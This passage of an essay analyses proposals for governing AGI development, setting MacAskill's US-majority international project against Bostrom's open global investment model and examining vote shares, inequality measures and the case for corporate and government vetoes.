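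The nonvoting equity could upset this balance. If private buyers took the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the equity would carry votes, and the United States' 52 percent would give it 67.5 percent of the votes, more than two thirds by itself. The only remaining check would be the requirement that other founders agree, which the plan's draft treaty omits. Counting votes as a share of all equity, including nonvoting equity, would solve the problem.

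Most countries would get some income but very little say. From the reserved 10 percent, India would receive about 1 percent of the equity and Nigeria less than 0.2 percent. A seat on the board requires more than 1 percent of the investment.

| Arrangement | Largest member's votes | Can it carry a decision alone? | Can it block one alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat from 1964 | 60.1% | Yes, except on fourteen kinds of important decision | Yes |
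| Intelsat's board from 1973 | At most 40% | No | Usually, if it has more than a third |
| CERN | The same as every other member's | No | Only where the rules require unanimity |
| IMF | About 16% | No | Where the rules require 85% |
| MacAskill's proposal | 52% | Yes, except on major decisions | Yes |

MacAskill does not trust votes alone to restrain the United States. He proposes placing half of the project's computing power in other founding countries and giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches to shut down the data centres. If possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights. Without measures like these, a country that had just built AGI could take over the data centres and ignore any vote it lost.

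The treaty would also be temporary. Members would agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's members kept a similar promise, but they had all expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought points out that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its lead in AI is growing. In 2017, Altman doubted Musk's promise that his control would be temporary, and America's allies would have as much reason to doubt a promise to renegotiate the treaty.

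### Bostrom's open global investment

Bostrom would leave AGI development to companies. Under his model, people and governments almost anywhere could buy shares in one or more AGI companies, and the host government would regulate those companies. He thinks the present situation already approximates this, so his paper is partly a case against nationalisation.

One of Bostrom's reasons is that property law is stronger than international agreements, which the United States has sometimes broken. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war unless both decided to stop. Congress ended this cooperation in 1946, and Britain had to recreate the technology at great expense. Even a ratified treaty can be overridden by a later American statute. By contrast, foreigners who own shares in an American company can sue in American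 courts under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes.

This is a good argument for protecting investors' money but a weaker one for protecting their votes, because the amendment allows a government to take property as long as it pays. Another of Bostrom's examples shows the difference. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux Nation, but the United States seized the land after gold was discovered there. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled the seizure illegal and awarded $100 million to the tribe, which has refused the money because it wants the land back. If a government bought out an AI company's shareholders at a fair price, they would likewise be compensated but lose control.

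Bostrom also argues that wide shareholding, besides discouraging a seizure, would give rival countries a share of the profits and so less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. He would encourage even strategic rivals to invest, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. But most of this incentive comes from the profits rather than the votes. Amazon would lose around $200 billion if someone seized Anthropic without compensation, even though its Anthropic stock carries no general vote. A rival government might care more about votes, because it would worry about what the company builds as well as about missing the gains.

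Bostrom's remaining reason is feasibility. Companies and their investors would prefer the model to nationalisation, and it needs neither a treaty nor huge public spending. None of this depends on what investors deserve. When Wei Dai objected that early investors had made the world more dangerous, Bostrom defended them by pointing to the existing rules.

Bostrom describes three classes of shares that have equal claims on profits but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The company might sell the others only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and might give the 1,000-vote shares to founders and other key parties. Bostrom suggests that the United States could use the right to buy these shares in negotiations, for example to persuade other countries to restrict exports of chip-making equipment.

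He intends the numbers only as an illustration and would ideally spread both votes and profits widely. Still, the illustration shows how quickly the two can come apart. In a company with 99 ordinary shares and a single 1,000-vote share, the holder of that one share has

1,000 / (1,000 + 99) = 91 percent of the votes.

A country that bought 20 of the ordinary shares would get a fifth of the profits and 1.8 percent of the votes. It would have a reason to want the company to succeed, but almost no say over what the company built.

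### Testing the inequality figures

Bostrom argues that global shareholding could be fairer than a public project run by one country. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient for global wealth is about 0.89, and he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership because financial assets are more concentrated than other wealth.

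For an American national project, he assumes that every American has an equal stake and nobody else has any. When a fraction *p* of humanity shares something equally, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population, so the coefficient is about 0.96.

The estimate for shareholding is rough and may be too low, because it depends heavily on how many people own any shares. If a fraction *q* of humanity owns shares, and the coefficient among those owners is *g*, the figure for everyone is

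*G* = 1 − *q*(1 − *g*)

If *g* is 0.8, 45 percent of humanity would have to own shares, directly or through a pension, for the overall figure to be 0.91. At the same *g*, shareholding would be more unequal than the American project if fewer than 21 percent owned shares. Bostrom doesn't estimate *q*, but he notes that the richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the country's publicly traded shares, so inequality among owners is high.

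The comparison also depends on choosing a narrow public project. A project that gave equal stakes to everyone in the United States and the European Union would cover nearly 10 percent of humanity and score just over 0.90, at the lower end of Bostrom's range for shareholding. But his assumption that all Americans would have equal influence probably makes the American project look more equal than it would be. Only a few congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president.

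A more serious problem is that the 0.90 to 0.92 measures how unequally shares are held, whereas the dispute is about control. If a few people held the 1,000-vote share in the example, and everyone else's votes were as unequal as share ownership, the coefficient for votes would be about 0.99. At Anthropic, if the votes outside the founders' 50.1 percent were distributed like world share ownership, the result would be about 0.96, the same as for the American project. Even that understates the founders' power, because they can decide every general vote when they agree.

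Many shareholders also have no vote because they invest through funds. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the companies of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Bostrom compares fund managers to elected representatives. But unlike citizens, who have equal votes, savers have influence over a fund in proportion to their money, and few people choose a pension for its managers' views on AI. Dai recalled that Anthropic offered him an early stake through a fund whose manager would have kept the votes. Some funds let their investors decide how to vote, which would make Bostrom's comparison more convincing.

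### The poor and "compared to what?"

Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model. He calls this unfortunate but asks, "compared to what?" They would probably have even less say over an American Manhattan Project or a company that sold no shares to the public. He adds that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who cannot afford them, and could decide democratically how to vote.

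At its listing price, 1 percent of Anthropic cost $15 billion, roughly three times Liberia's annual GDP. A government that poor would have better uses for the money than a minority stake in a technology company, particularly one whose founders can outvote everyone else.

"Compared to what?" is a good reply to someone who prefers an ideal world government that nobody knows how to create, but a weaker one to someone who suggests a modest change to Bostrom's own model. The company could set aside shares for poor countries, much as MacAskill would reserve 10 percent of his project's equity. Bostrom says that, ideally, a UN-controlled body might own some of the shares. The company could also cap the largest holder's votes, as Intelsat did. Existing owners might resist, but these changes are much less far-fetched than a world government.

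### Two vetoes

Bostrom's best argument for involving a company is that a dangerous project would need approval from two bodies. The company could decline to develop or release a system, and the government could forbid it from doing so. A government running its own project would need only its own approval. Anthropic's refusal of some military uses in 2026 suggests that a company's veto could be valuable.

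Two vetoes give more protection the more independent they are. Suppose the company and the government would each wrongly approve 20 percent of dangerous systems. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 percent get past both. If they rely on the same tests and the same experts, the figure could be close to 20 percent. Bostrom expects that if AI advances very quickly, effective oversight may require "an unusually close coupling between the company and the government". That might help officials understand what the company is doing, but it would also make the two more likely to make the same mistake. Two vetoes give no protection against a system that both the company and the government want, such as one for spying on the government's critics.

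The company's veto also does not have to belong to its investors. Founders, trustees or employees could use it, and investors who wanted a quick return might be the least likely to use it. An investor with decisive control of the company would in effect hold one of the two vetoes personally.

One commenter on Bostrom's paper worried that people inside a company might shape a superintelligence to benefit themselves at the expense of everyone else, including other shareholders. Bostrom replied that government officials and heads of charities also abuse their positions, so critics need to show that companies are worse. That is a fair defence of companies against governments, but if people in every kind of institution are tempted this way, it is risky to let any one of them outvote all the others.

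### What bargaining can justify

The feasibility argument depends on predictions about what powerful people will refuse. In a 1991 lecture, the philosopher G. A. Cohen illustrated the problem with a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, and that this child will be returned only if the parents pay, so the parents should pay. The premises may be true and the advice sound, but the kidnapper makes the second premise true, and so cannot use the argument to show that the parents owe the money.

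Unlike a kidnapper, an investor is usually free to withhold what others want, just as the United States was free to build its own satellites. But the comparison still shows that a party's refusal to join without a majority gives others a reason to accept that demand, not a reason to think the party is entitled to a majority.

Bargaining can still justify some weighting of votes. Members who pay more, or depend more on a project, may reasonably want protection against others spending their money carelessly. Smaller members may prefer a minor role in a joint project to none. If members agree freely and do better than they would have without the project, they have little ground to complain about their share of the votes on its budget. Intelsat met this standard fairly well, though its European members had few alternatives.

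A decisive share of the votes is much harder to justify this way, because large contributors often accept less. The United States gave up its majority at Intelsat and stayed for decades, and it remains in the IMF with 16 percent of the votes. Anthropic's investors accepted almost no control when it listed. A veto over particular decisions, or a guaranteed right to withdraw, would address many of the fears that lead contributors to ask for a majority. Anyone who claims that an AI project cannot go ahead unless its largest funder has decisive control should therefore have to show that the funder has rejected these lesser protections.

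Even if the funder has turned them down, the bargain binds only those who made it. Nigeria's citizens would not have consented to letting the founders in MacAskill's plan decide when to deploy AGI, and people who own no shares would not have consented to the share classes in Bostrom's. They might still have reason to prefer either plan to an uncontrolled race. That reason would last only as long as the race was the likely alternative, so the votes should come up for renewal on a fixed date, and the largest contributor alone should not be able to block a change to them.
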